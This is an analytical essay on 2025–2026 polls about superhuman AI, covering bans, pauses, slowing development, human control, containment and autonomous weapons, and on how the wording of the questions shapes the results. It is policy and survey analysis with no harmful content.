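When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most common answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The companies developing AI came fourth. The order was similar for expert-level AI. The Future of Life Institute says around half of adults chose scientific organisations, either international or independent.

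Low scorers on the quiz ranked the companies first as decision-makers. Among the 34% who want confirmation before development, a person who trusts the companies to decide might accept their word that a system is safe, while another might expect an international panel of scientists to sign off. The two might also differ on what counts as proof.

On rules for advanced AI in general, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed it. A similar share wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Support for an immediate pause until developers prove safety was 64%. This result comes from a different question than the one showing that 64% are unconvinced about superhuman AI. Many respondents backed several of these approaches, though not all of them are compatible.

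Two-thirds of adults (67%) thought that someone would develop superhuman AI, and only 23% thought that governments or technical obstacles would prevent it. At least 31% must therefore oppose building it before it is proven safe and controllable, or at all, and still expect someone to build it. About half expected superhuman AI within five years, and the same share expected expert-level AI within two. Two-thirds thought that advanced AI developed without proper safeguards would have a more than 60% chance of doing significant harm to humanity.

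### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the poll's results alongside its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, to be lifted only once there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. An introductory paragraph welcomes "innovative AI tools" and distinguishes them from superintelligence.

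The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Within weeks almost 65,000 people had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the count later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Because people choose whether to sign, the count can't show what share of the public agrees, which is what the poll was meant to measure.

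However, the poll covers only part of the appeal. Its middle option required confirmation of safety and control but not public buy-in, so a respondent who would accept superhuman AI as soon as scientists were satisfied, whatever the public thought, could have chosen it. The statement also does not specify how much support would count as "strong", which leaves a lot of room for argument if, say, the 30% who want superhuman AI never to exist do not change their minds.

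### From the report to the headlines

In its press release, the Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable". Bryson Gillette describes the option as "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe", without mentioning scientists. The press release's wording is much closer to the first half of the statement, and it gives the impression that the public had endorsed a particular test.

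The press release also leaves out the word "never". Readers will take "until" to mean that 64% would accept superhuman AI once scientists agree, but only 34% gave that answer. The wording is fair in a narrow sense, since people who never want superhuman AI also don't want it before scientists agree. The institute's longer summary mentions both groups. A Fortune report, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025), repeated the shorter version, with "provably safe and controllable" as the condition. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, covered both groups by writing that about two in three adults think nobody should create superintelligence, "at least until" there is proof of safety. Transformer gave the two figures separately and disclosed that the institute donates to its publisher.

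Max Tegmark, the institute's president, made a bolder claim in the press release, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", and added that experts wanted a ban. The 95% is everyone except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. It includes the 16% whose position was ambiguous, the roughly 4% who took none of the positions and the 11% who wanted companies to proceed through normal business processes. This last group did not clearly reject a race, because the leading AI companies were already in one in 2025, as the institute itself argues. 64% clearly rejected a race, or 80% if every ambiguous answer is counted as a rejection.

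The word "race" is also the institute's own. The closest item in the poll was about competing with other countries, which 59% considered a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Most of those people did not want development as fast as possible, and people can consistently see a reason to compete and still reject a race. But a campaign for racing could quote the 59% with about as much justification as Tegmark has for quoting 95%.

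The institute also describes the 5% as the only supporters of "fast, unregulated development", which it calls the status quo. But the option they chose was about speed, and another part of the poll contradicts the institute's description. When respondents rated different approaches to regulation, 39% of low scorers supported unrestricted development. Low scorers make up 15% of the sample, so those supporters alone amount to nearly 6% of all adults.

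Bryson Gillette's report also contains a mistake. Its summary puts the share bought in to expert-level AI at "just under 1-in-10", but its tables put it at 17%. The tables are probably right, because with 17% the three groups add up to 96%, as they do for superhuman AI. 17% is also just under one in five, which suggests the summary has a typo.

### The dispute over how a ban would work

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected that the signatories had not explained how their prohibition would work. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by a signatory, Ball argued that any concrete version would be much less pleasant to sign. He said that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but that coordination would give a global body enormous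 power over the technology, which he thought might be worse.

The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of values can be useful before anyone has a plan, because it lets people with the same concern find out how many others share it. They can work out policies afterwards, he said. He also questioned whether a ban would have to take the form Ball imagined, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the statement to calls for a ban on child labour, whose supporters did not first have to define "child" or "labour".

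Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" part because he could not see how the research needed to establish safety would continue under a prohibition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, had assumed that this part was a concession to people like Ball.

Ball developed the point in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate. He argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts of superintelligence and test them in a confined setting to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, he argued, only an officially approved group could do that, and it would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. If he is right, the 34% who want confirmation first face a choice the poll did not give them, between letting a small group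 build superhuman AI to test it and accepting that their conditional ban would never end.

Tegmark answered that other industries show safety in advance. The builder of a nuclear reactor has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below a set limit before construction starts, and a law could likewise require an AI company to persuade independent experts that it can keep a system under control. Such a law would not need to define superintelligence. Ball replied that regulators approve an aircraft by checking specific properties of its parts, down to the chemistry of the turbine blades, and that nobody knows which properties to check in an AI that can do almost anything. thezvi argues that proof of safety is probably impossible for a superintelligence, but that developers could still be held to an acceptable level of risk.

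Tegmark's proposal deals with the problem of definition fairly well, but it is no longer much of a ban. Ball pointed out that it amounts to licensing. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, had already described it in the press release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although Tegmark said in the same release that experts wanted a ban. The poll supports licensing more directly than a ban, since nearly three-quarters of adults favoured testing AI the way regulators test medicines.

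Ball also predicted that a licensing body would look beyond the danger of AI taking over, and that unions and other groups would press it to block otherwise harmless systems that threatened jobs. The poll suggests that he is right about the pressure. In it, 61% called mass unemployment a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, nearly as many as the 64% who worried about systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways. Tegmark agreed that the signatories had different motives. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried about losing control, Bannon objected to workers becoming dependent on handouts, and some religious leaders objected to a loss of human dignity. Since public buy-in is a condition, public concern about jobs or dignity could still block an AI that every scientist considered controllable.

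Alexander's defence works for the statement, which was meant to show that many people share a goal. It also works for the poll, as long as nobody treats the 64% as support for a particular law. Respondents had weighed cures and extinction but had read nothing about a monopoly on research or what other countries might do.

By September 2026, Sanders and Casar had proposed a bill that, according to Common Dreams, would outlaw AI systems capable of "surpassing human cognition and resisting human attempts to shut them down". If a system has to meet both criteria, a superhuman AI that could not resist being shut down would remain legal. That might satisfy many of the 34% who wanted confirmation that superhuman AI can be controlled, but not the 30% who never want it built.

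## May AI act without human approval?

The Sanders and Casar bill, as Common Dreams describes it, is about both an AI's intelligence and its ability to resist being shut down. In a January 2025 poll for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, YouGov asked 2,344 UK adults separately about intelligence and escape. It found that 75% supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment, meaning the computer system to which its operators confine it, compared with 60% for AI that is smarter than humans.

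### Escape and intelligence

ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports the level of support for ten measures. YouGov collected the answers online on 16 and 17 January and weighted them to match the adult population.

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Mandatory tests of advanced AI by the government's AI Safety Institute | 82% |
| Holding companies legally accountable for harm from AI | 82% |
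| Monitoring large clusters of computers | 76% |
| Prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| Making the AI Safety Institute a regulator | 74% |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| A licensing regime | 71% |
| Prohibiting AI that could repeatedly improve itself | 63% |
| Prohibiting AI that is smarter than humans | 60% |

These are ControlAI's short labels for the questions, and they are ambiguous. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) describes the 87% as support for a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release, which is much stricter than "safety regime" necessarily implies. It describes the item on self-improvement as covering AI that can make itself "smarter or more powerful", and the item on breaking out as covering AI that can escape, whether or not it tries.

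With this many respondents, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 2 points, so the gap between 75% and 60% is unlikely to be due to chance. At least 15% of British adults must support a ban on AI that could break out but not a ban on AI smarter than humans. Some of them may have had no opinion about smarter-than-human AI. Others may be happy for a superhuman AI to run the power grid as long as it stays contained, which is close to wanting humans to keep final control.

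People could be equally worried about escape from control and superhuman intelligence, and still be readier to ban AI that can escape, because the ability to escape offers them no benefit. An AI smarter than any human might find a cure for dementia. Greater support for a ban on AI that can escape therefore doesn't necessarily show that escape worries people more.

The rest of the table fits this explanation fairly well. Support for the ban on escape is about the same as for licensing or for monitoring computers, so it isn't unusually high. The bans on self-improvement and superior intelligence stand out for their low support, and both are abilities that people might want an AI to have. Self-improvement is also a way for an AI to get beyond human control. If respondents cared most about control, support for banning it might be nearer 75% than 60%, though many people may not have seen the connection.

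The bans may also overlap more than respondents realised. An AI that far exceeds human ability could probably escape most confinement. If so, a strict ban on AI that *can* break out would also ban superhuman AI, and some of the 15% would have supported that without meaning to.

The 87% backed proof of safety before release, which is different from a conditional ban on superhuman AI. That requirement applies to AI systems in general, and it wouldn't stop a company from building a superhuman AI and using it internally without ever releasing it. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe", but the prohibition supported by the 60% had no conditions.

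YouGov polled Britons again in August 2026, asking which rules should be in place to prevent outbreaks of rogue AI. It found that 64% supported making companies legally liable for damage and 61% supported stricter government regulation of testing. Both figures are about 20 points below the closest results from January 2025. A change in format is a more likely cause than Britons becoming more relaxed, which would be surprising. The 2026 shares add up to far more than 100%, so people could evidently choose several rules from a list, and picking a rule from a list takes more conviction than supporting it when asked about it separately. The 75% support for banning AI that could escape might also be lower in a list format.

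### Human control as a job for government

In September 2026, AP-NORC asked US adults directly about human control as one of several aims for the US government's approach to AI. Roughly 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important.

Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on this question, with AP-NORC reporting "similar shares" in both parties. The same poll found a wider gap on the pace of AI development, which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans called too fast.

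Respondents rated some aims as more important than others. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report on the poll, protecting workers scored about as high as human control, but only about half of adults called promoting innovation very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

Losing human control of AI ranks below some other worries when polls ask about several. In June 2026, the public affairs firm Narrative Strategies asked 1,033 registered voters to tick any concerns they had about AI. Humans losing control of powerful systems (46%) came behind misinformation and scams (59%), privacy (50%) and jobs (48%). Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to tick loss of control (50% to 44%), but with about 460 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance. The Foundation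 for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reports that voters who have to choose the greater worry lean towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control.

These results are consistent with AP-NORC's. They suggest that the 8 in 10 includes many people who think of human control as an obvious duty of government and have not thought much about losing it. Similarly, most people would call it very important that the government keeps nuclear power stations safe, but few would list a meltdown among their main worries.

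Some people may not think that AI could escape human control. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed in October 2025 that generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, "can only do what humans tell them to do". People who believe this can't be very worried about an AI that defies its operators. When they say that AI should stay under human control, they may mean that the government should restrain the companies, or that an official should check a computer's decisions about their benefits.

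### Who makes the final call

In the Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults, fewer than one in ten would give an unsupervised AI the final say on individual decisions such as hiring, loans and parole. Rutgers University had found similar results in New Jersey in 2025, where between 7% and 9% would let AI make the final decision.

Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the 2026 report, concludes that people "draw the line at letting AI make unsupervised decisions" with serious effects on human lives. Between 45% and 54% of Americans, depending on the decision, go further and think AI should play no part at all. For parole, 26% would accept AI as an assistant, and at most 36% would give it any role, including deciding alone.

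Distrust of AI's intentions explains only part of this. In the same survey, 46% were confident that AI would act in the public interest, but fewer than 10% would let it decide on its own whom to hire. More than a third of adults therefore had that confidence in AI but did not support letting it make hiring decisions on its own.

People who want a human to approve AI's actions might think that AI has good aims but makes too many mistakes. That would be a reasonable view of the AI they know. Eom and colleagues found that 74% of Americans agree that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive. If mistakes are their only objection, demand for human approval should fade as AI improves, and a superhuman AI would face little resistance.

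Some people may object however much AI improves, because some decisions, such as whether to parole a prisoner or which district loses power in a shortage, have no answer that can be checked. Parole, for example, depends partly on mercy and on how much risk the public should bear. A superhuman AI would presumably face many such decisions, so the Rutgers list may be a better guide to them than decisions with checkable answers.

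### When the AI is more accurate than the doctor

Whether a medical scan shows a tumour is a question with a checkable answer. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults to suppose "it were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human" at reading scans, and then asked whether they would prefer to rely on information from the AI alone, a human alone, or both. Most (81%) chose both, while 14% chose only the human and 3% only the AI.

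Quinnipiac's interviewers called landlines and mobile phones at random, so the sample is better than most. The margin of error is 3.3 points, including the effect of weighting. Few people in any group trusted the AI alone. The share was 4% among Republicans and 1% among Democrats, and it was highest, at 5%, in households with incomes over $200,000. Support for relying on a human alone varied more with income, from 20% in households below $50,000 to 8% in those above $200,000.

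Hardly anyone switched to the AI when told it was proven more accurate than a human. Doubt about the AI's competence therefore can't be the only reason people want a human, unless respondents did not accept the premise or thought two readings would be better than one.

Many people probably doubted the premise. In the same poll, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributes the result on scans to this lack of trust. But 21% trusted AI most or almost all of the time. Even if this group included everyone who chose the AI alone and everyone who gave no answer, about 15% of adults must trust AI's information and still want a human to read their scans. Distrust also doesn't easily explain why people chose the combination of AI and a human, since a patient who thought the tool was no good would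 more likely have chosen only a human, as 14% did.

The case for two readings is much stronger. Suppose that 1,000 scans show a tumour, and that the AI misses 40 of them and the radiologist 100. If their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, the radiologist will miss a tenth of the 40 that the AI missed, which is 4. A hospital that follows up whenever either of them sees something will then miss 4 tumours where the AI alone would have missed 40. In general, the share that both miss is

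$$m_{\text{AI}} \times P(\text{human misses} \mid \text{AI misses})$$

where $m_{\text{AI}}$ is the share the AI misses. With the numbers above it is $0.04 \times 0.10 = 0.004$.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because the AI and the radiologist are likely to miss the same faint tumours. Using both would also produce more false alarms. If the AI wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients and the radiologist 8%, following up every flag would mean calling back up to 13% of healthy patients. Even so, a patient who cares only about accuracy has good reason to want both. The 81% could be mostly such patients, in which case the figure would be very weak evidence about whether people want humans to keep authority.

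Quinnipiac also didn't specify what happens when the two disagree. If the radiologist makes the final decision and always follows her own reading, the hospital misses 100 tumours, as many as it would without the AI. "A combination" therefore covers arrangements that miss 4 tumours and others that miss 100. Her veto improves on the AI alone only if she is good at spotting which of its readings are wrong, which isn't easy when she is the less accurate reader overall.

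To test whether people want a human to decide for reasons other than accuracy, pollsters could ask whether the doctor should be able to overrule the AI even if this meant that the hospital missed more cancers. The closest evidence from Quinnipiac is the 14% who wanted only a human. Those who accepted the premise that the AI was more accurate were knowingly choosing the less accurate reader, but it isn't clear how many accepted it.

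British polling suggests that people might want human approval for reasons other than doubts about AI's accuracy. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) found that about nine in ten British adults thought AI for detecting cancer was broadly beneficial. But 56% were concerned about relying on it too heavily in place of professional judgement, and 47% about the difficulty of knowing who is responsible for mistakes. A more accurate AI would make fewer mistakes, but it could still be unclear who was responsible for them.

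NatCen found in 2024/25 that 65% of UK adults would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal to a human against its decisions. With an appeal, the AI acts without prior approval, and a person can reverse the decision afterwards. This is much closer to final control than approval is, though on a small scale. Appeals also suit an AI that makes thousands of decisions a second, because a person only has to review the disputed ones.

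Answers to these questions depend heavily on the options that pollsters offer. Quinnipiac also asked whether people would be willing to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule. 80% were unwilling and 15% were willing. Five times as many people would work for an AI boss as would rely only on an AI that reads scans better than a doctor. They probably don't trust AI more with management than with radiology. The scan question let people choose to have a human and an AI share the work, but the supervisor question did not. Without that option, many of the 81% who chose it would have had to decide between the more accurate AI and a human, which would have been much better evidence about human control.

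### Weapons that fire on their own

Most Americans still seem to want autonomous weapons banned after reading arguments against a ban. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey of 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025. Respondents read a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from both sides had reviewed. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work for an international treaty banning weapons "that use AI to fire on targets autonomously", with a UN agency to enforce it, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats.

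The respondents came from opt-in panels, which is a weakness, but few other polls on human control gave people any arguments against it. The proposal was also fairly demanding, because it would bind the United States, which has been developing such weapons since 2023, and give a UN agency a say over American arms. People who wanted a human to fire the weapon but disliked the UN had a reason to say no, so the 74% may understate support for human approval. But a treaty would also stop other countries' weapons, and some people may have supported it for that reason alone.

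In a poll by ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, 79% of Americans agreed that the decision to use lethal force should always rest with a person in the end. In the same poll, 75% said that AI is not *yet* reliable enough to make life-or-death decisions for the military unless humans oversee it. At least 54% must hold both views. Although "always" seems to rule out a change of mind once AI improves, these people may have agreed to it because of AI's current faults. The share who want a permanent human veto without also thinking that today's AI is unreliable could be as low as about 4%.

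People are more willing to let AI work on military decisions if a person could still stop the attack. Quinnipiac found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. If ITIF's respondents were similar to Quinnipiac's, at least 15% of Americans would let an AI choose the target but leave the decision to fire to a human. However, a hurried officer may confirm every target without checking it.

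### From one decision to final control

One can argue from these polls that people would want humans to keep final control over superhuman AI. People want a human involved even when an AI is better at the task, so they must value something that better AI can't provide. That should matter more when the stakes are higher, and the stakes are highest with a superhuman AI that has power over a whole society. A wish for control would also fit the October 2025 poll, in which about two-thirds called loss of control a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

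Its weakest point is the claim that people value something other than performance. A human reader of scans is useful because she catches some of the tumours the AI misses. As the AI gets better, the tumours it misses will increasingly be ones no human could see, and $P(\text{human misses} \mid \text{AI misses})$ will approach 1. The second reading then adds nothing. Patients who wanted it for accuracy would have no reason to keep it, and they may be most of the 81%. With a superhuman AI, this would happen in nearly every field at once.

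People who want someone to take responsibility or hear appeals would still want a human. Their reasons apply to superhuman AI better than concern for accuracy does. But a judge who hears an appeal has to understand the decision well enough to see what is wrong with it. If the AI has reorganised the power grid in a way that no engineer can follow, a formal right of appeal could be useless.

Single decisions also take place in a world where humans already have final control. A hospital that lets AI read its scans can cancel the contract, and a patient who dislikes the result can go elsewhere. Some of the 3% who would rely on the AI alone may be comfortable with that because humans keep this control, and they might strongly oppose an AI that nobody could remove. Answers about scans could therefore understate the wish for final control as easily as overstate it.

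The polls also don't show what people would choose when humans can no longer approve every decision. Almost nobody in the Rutgers survey would let AI decide alone, but a superhuman AI would lose much of its value if it had to wait for approval each time. Some respondents would probably settle for an off switch, others would rather not have the AI, and a few might give up on supervision. A poll about loans and parole can't distinguish between these groups.

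It also matters which human has control. In the questions about scans it is a doctor, whom most people have reason to trust. A company or a government would more likely control a superhuman AI, and people trust these much less. Only 9% of Britons in the ControlAI poll trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when they discuss AI regulation. When ITIF asked Americans whom they trust on AI decisions, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, more than chose any other group. The military and AI companies got 14% each, and 25% were not sure.

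When Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, 5% said yes, 47% said no and 46% did not know enough to say. Someone who wants a doctor to check her scan might therefore be unhappy with a superhuman AI that obeys its makers perfectly. She might want a public body to control it, or want nobody to build it. She might even prefer an AI that could refuse some of its owners' orders, though none of these polls tested this.

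## Slower, paused or never: why views on pace do not settle the end state

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 77% wanted US companies either to slow down or to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. People who agree that development should slow down or stop for now can still disagree completely about where AI should end up.

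Imagine two sisters, Ruth and Clare, who both tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast. Ruth would like superhuman AI in about 2060. She hopes it will cure diseases, and thinks engineers need until then to make sure people can always overrule it or switch it off. Clare likes the AI that translates her letters and would be glad if it improved, but she never wants anyone to build AI that outdoes the best humans at nearly everything.

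### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Slowing means development continues at a lower speed. Pausing means it halts for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Stopping means it ends with no plan to resume. Pollsters don't always use the words this way. For example, Quinnipiac's option to "stop" until safety can be evaluated is a pause, because it includes a condition for starting again.

Ruth could get what she wants from either slowing or pausing. Suppose superhuman AI is five years away at the speed of 2026, which is roughly what half of Americans expected in the October 2025 poll. If it is $T$ years away at present speed and developers work at a fraction $s$ of that speed, it will arrive after

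$$\frac{T}{s}$$

years. At half speed it would take ten years and arrive in 2036. To arrive in 2060, 34 years away, $s$ would have to be $5/34$, or about 15% of present speed. A pause of 29 years followed by five years at full speed would lead to the same date. Real progress is less regular than this, but the sums show how much "slow down" leaves open. One respondent might mean a delay of a year and another a delay of a generation.

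Slowing development would not give Clare what she wants, because even at a tenth of the present speed, superhuman AI would arrive in 2076. She needs developers to stop, or to pause until they meet a condition they can never meet. If a law paused development until developers proved it safe, and such proof turned out to be impossible, only Clare would be happy with the result, although Ruth would have supported the pause too.

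### Pace since February 2026

The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast stayed close to two-thirds for most of 2026. The lowest figure, 57%, comes from Blue Rose Research (2026), which surveyed 6,594 people through online panels in March. The highest, 71%, comes from a poll that YouGov ran with The Economist from 9 to 11 May. YouGov asked a similar question three weeks later and found 65%. Sampling error or a small change in wording explains this six-point drop better than a change in opinion does.

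| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research, March | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | about 12% |
| AP-NORC, late September | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% |

Between the Pew and AP-NORC polls, "about right" rose by eight points and "too slow" by six. Those 14 points nearly match the 16% who told Pew they were not sure. This probably means that undecided people mostly avoid "too fast" when a pollster makes them choose, and that opinion moved very little in seven months.

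The speed people want may have changed even though the results on pace stayed flat, because the question asks them to compare the speed they want with the speed they see. If AI development accelerated during 2026, someone who said "about right" in February could say "too fast" in September while still wanting the same speed, and a steady 64% could mean that people had become more tolerant of speed. Some people who answer "too fast" may also be expressing surprise. In March, a slight majority told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

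The gap between the parties widened, if the polls are comparable. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's late September poll, the share was 22 points higher among Democrats than Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump had by then pushed back against slowing AI down, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Some Republicans may have followed him. The two pollsters may also count party supporters differently, and Republicans who were unsure in June may have said "about right" in September. The parties still agreed on keeping AI under human control, so views on pace seem to depend more on current politics.

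People like Ruth are not rare. Blue Rose Research also found that 44% of respondents were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic. Since 57% said AI was moving too fast, at least 16% thought so without being pessimistic about its future.

Others may want a slower pace for reasons unrelated to superhuman AI. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job, and described self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Such trucks are far from superhuman, and a ten-year delay could resolve that concern for a driver close to retirement, whatever developers built afterwards.

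### The September polls

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that a researcher left Anthropic, a leading AI developer, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the top US companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. A poll respondent who favoured a slower pace in September 2026 could therefore be agreeing with the industry's own leaders, who were all still building more powerful AI.

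In the headline for its poll, published on 18 September, CBS News said Americans want to "slow development but not stop it". It described people as optimistic about scientific advances from AI, concerned about jobs, and more pessimistic than optimistic overall. Slowing down is a natural choice for someone with both hopes and fears.

But the headline is about AI development as a whole, and stopping that would mean giving up better translation and better cancer tests along with superhuman AI. Clare doesn't want that, so if she had to choose between slowing AI development and stopping it, she would probably choose to slow it. She would then be counted among the Americans who do not want to stop AI. A preference for not stopping AI is therefore weak evidence that people want, or would even accept, superhuman AI.

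Public First, a London polling company, put a different choice to 2,064 US adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% said AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The other 21% chose neither. The reported margin of error of 2.2 points apparently does not account for weighting.

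"Good enough" is the closest that any of these questions comes to describing an end state. Taken literally, it means that someone who picks it never needs anything better than today's AI. But the option combines that judgement with a pause, which developers can end, and with the aim of reducing risk, which they might achieve. Ruth thinks AI is nowhere near good enough, because it hasn't cured the diseases she cares about, but she would like a pause so that engineers can work on control. Neither option fits her well, and if she picks the pause, her answer will look the same as that of someone who is content with today's AI.

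Some people who think AI could destroy humanity do not support a pause. In the Public First poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Together these groups made up 63% of adults, while 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of adults saw a moderate risk or worse and did not choose the pause. Landymore reports that 22% thought the risk very small or non-existent.

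The partisan divide over a pause is fairly mild. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue, and a 4-point gap in a subgroup is small enough to be due to chance. Landymore reports that equal shares of both groups were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity, so the most alarmed Americans are not concentrated in one party.

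Quinnipiac's poll, published on 30 September, shows the same gap between concern about AI and support for stopping it. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% had little or no concern. Only 30% chose the option to stop. At least 43% of adults therefore had some concern about human survival but did not choose even a conditional stop, and at least 8% of adults were very concerned and did not choose it.

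Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and people can be concerned about a danger without expecting it. In YouGov's June poll, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed with a much stronger claim, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. People who think AI could bring either catastrophe or cures have a reason to go slowly, while people who are certain of catastrophe have a reason to stop for good. But in the October 2025 poll, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, eight points more than agreed with the claim YouGov tested. If opinion was similar at both times, some people want to rule it out forever without expecting it to kill everyone.

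Human control may not remove the danger that most concerns people. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Delay would address the larger group's concern if it gave societies time to build defences against criminals and hostile governments, but proof that superhuman AI always obeys its owners might make that group more worried.

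Many people accept slower AI development in exchange for safety but do not want it for its own sake. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% backed independent safety standards even if they slowed development, while 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. At least 9% of adults would therefore accept a slowdown but did not choose one when asked about pace directly. If safety testing became quick and cheap, they would presumably be happy for AI to arrive sooner.

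### A majority for a ban, and a public that would not stop AI

Around 60% of people oppose superhuman AI or want a ban on it, yet Americans also want AI development slowed but not stopped. One explanation is that the polls on bans asked about AI smarter than humans, while CBS News wrote about AI development in general. Someone could consistently support a ban on superhuman AI and oppose stopping all AI development.

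Most people probably picture something fairly modest when a pollster says "AI". In YouGov's June poll, 43% rated AI's thinking and reasoning as worse than a human's, 21% as about the same and 17% as better. Outright rejection of AI in general is also hard to find. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, about half disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits, and 35.6% thought it would be irresponsible *not* to create it.

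In the October 2025 poll, "never" was 13 points more popular for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, which is the cleanest measure of how much answers depend on the kind of AI being asked about. The difference between AI in general and superhuman AI is presumably larger, since few people would ban the translation software on their phones.

The other explanation is that the questions offer different options. When a question about a ban has no middle choice, everyone who dislikes the prospect of superhuman AI chooses the ban, including Ruth, who would rather have a ban in 2026 than superhuman AI in 2031. The October 2025 poll also offered a conditional ban, and support for a categorical ban was about half what it is in polls without that option.

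Polls on powerful AI short of superintelligence show a similar pattern. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, 47% chose it and 30% chose a conditional stop. Public First seems to have offered only a pause or continued development, and 48% chose the pause. If the two samples had similar views, a little over a third of the people who prefer slowing down would choose a pause when slowing down isn't an option. This is only a rough estimate, because the wording of the questions also differed.

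Taking away the option to stop has the reverse effect. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to manage potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, which need not be a slow one. Clare would have to choose it because neither option let her say "never", and an engineer who wants superhuman AI by 2030 with plenty of testing would choose it too.

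Some people will choose both slowing and pausing if a poll lets them. In the October 2025 poll from the Future of Life Institute (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both. The two positions are compatible if development pauses first and then resumes slowly, but a newspaper could have used the same respondents for a headline about slowing AI or one about halting it.

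The wordings support both explanations. The questions are about different kinds of AI, which is enough to remove the contradiction, because people can oppose superhuman AI without giving up AI in general. The difference in answer options better explains why the majority for a ban is so large, since about half of that majority seems to prefer a conditional ban when that is an option.

A pollster could test both at once by splitting one sample at random into four groups. Two groups would answer a question about AI in general and two about superhuman AI. Within each pair, one group would choose only between allowing and banning it, and the other could also choose to allow it once humans can control it. With 2,000 respondents there would be 500 in each group, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be at most

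$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500}+\frac{0.25}{500}}$$

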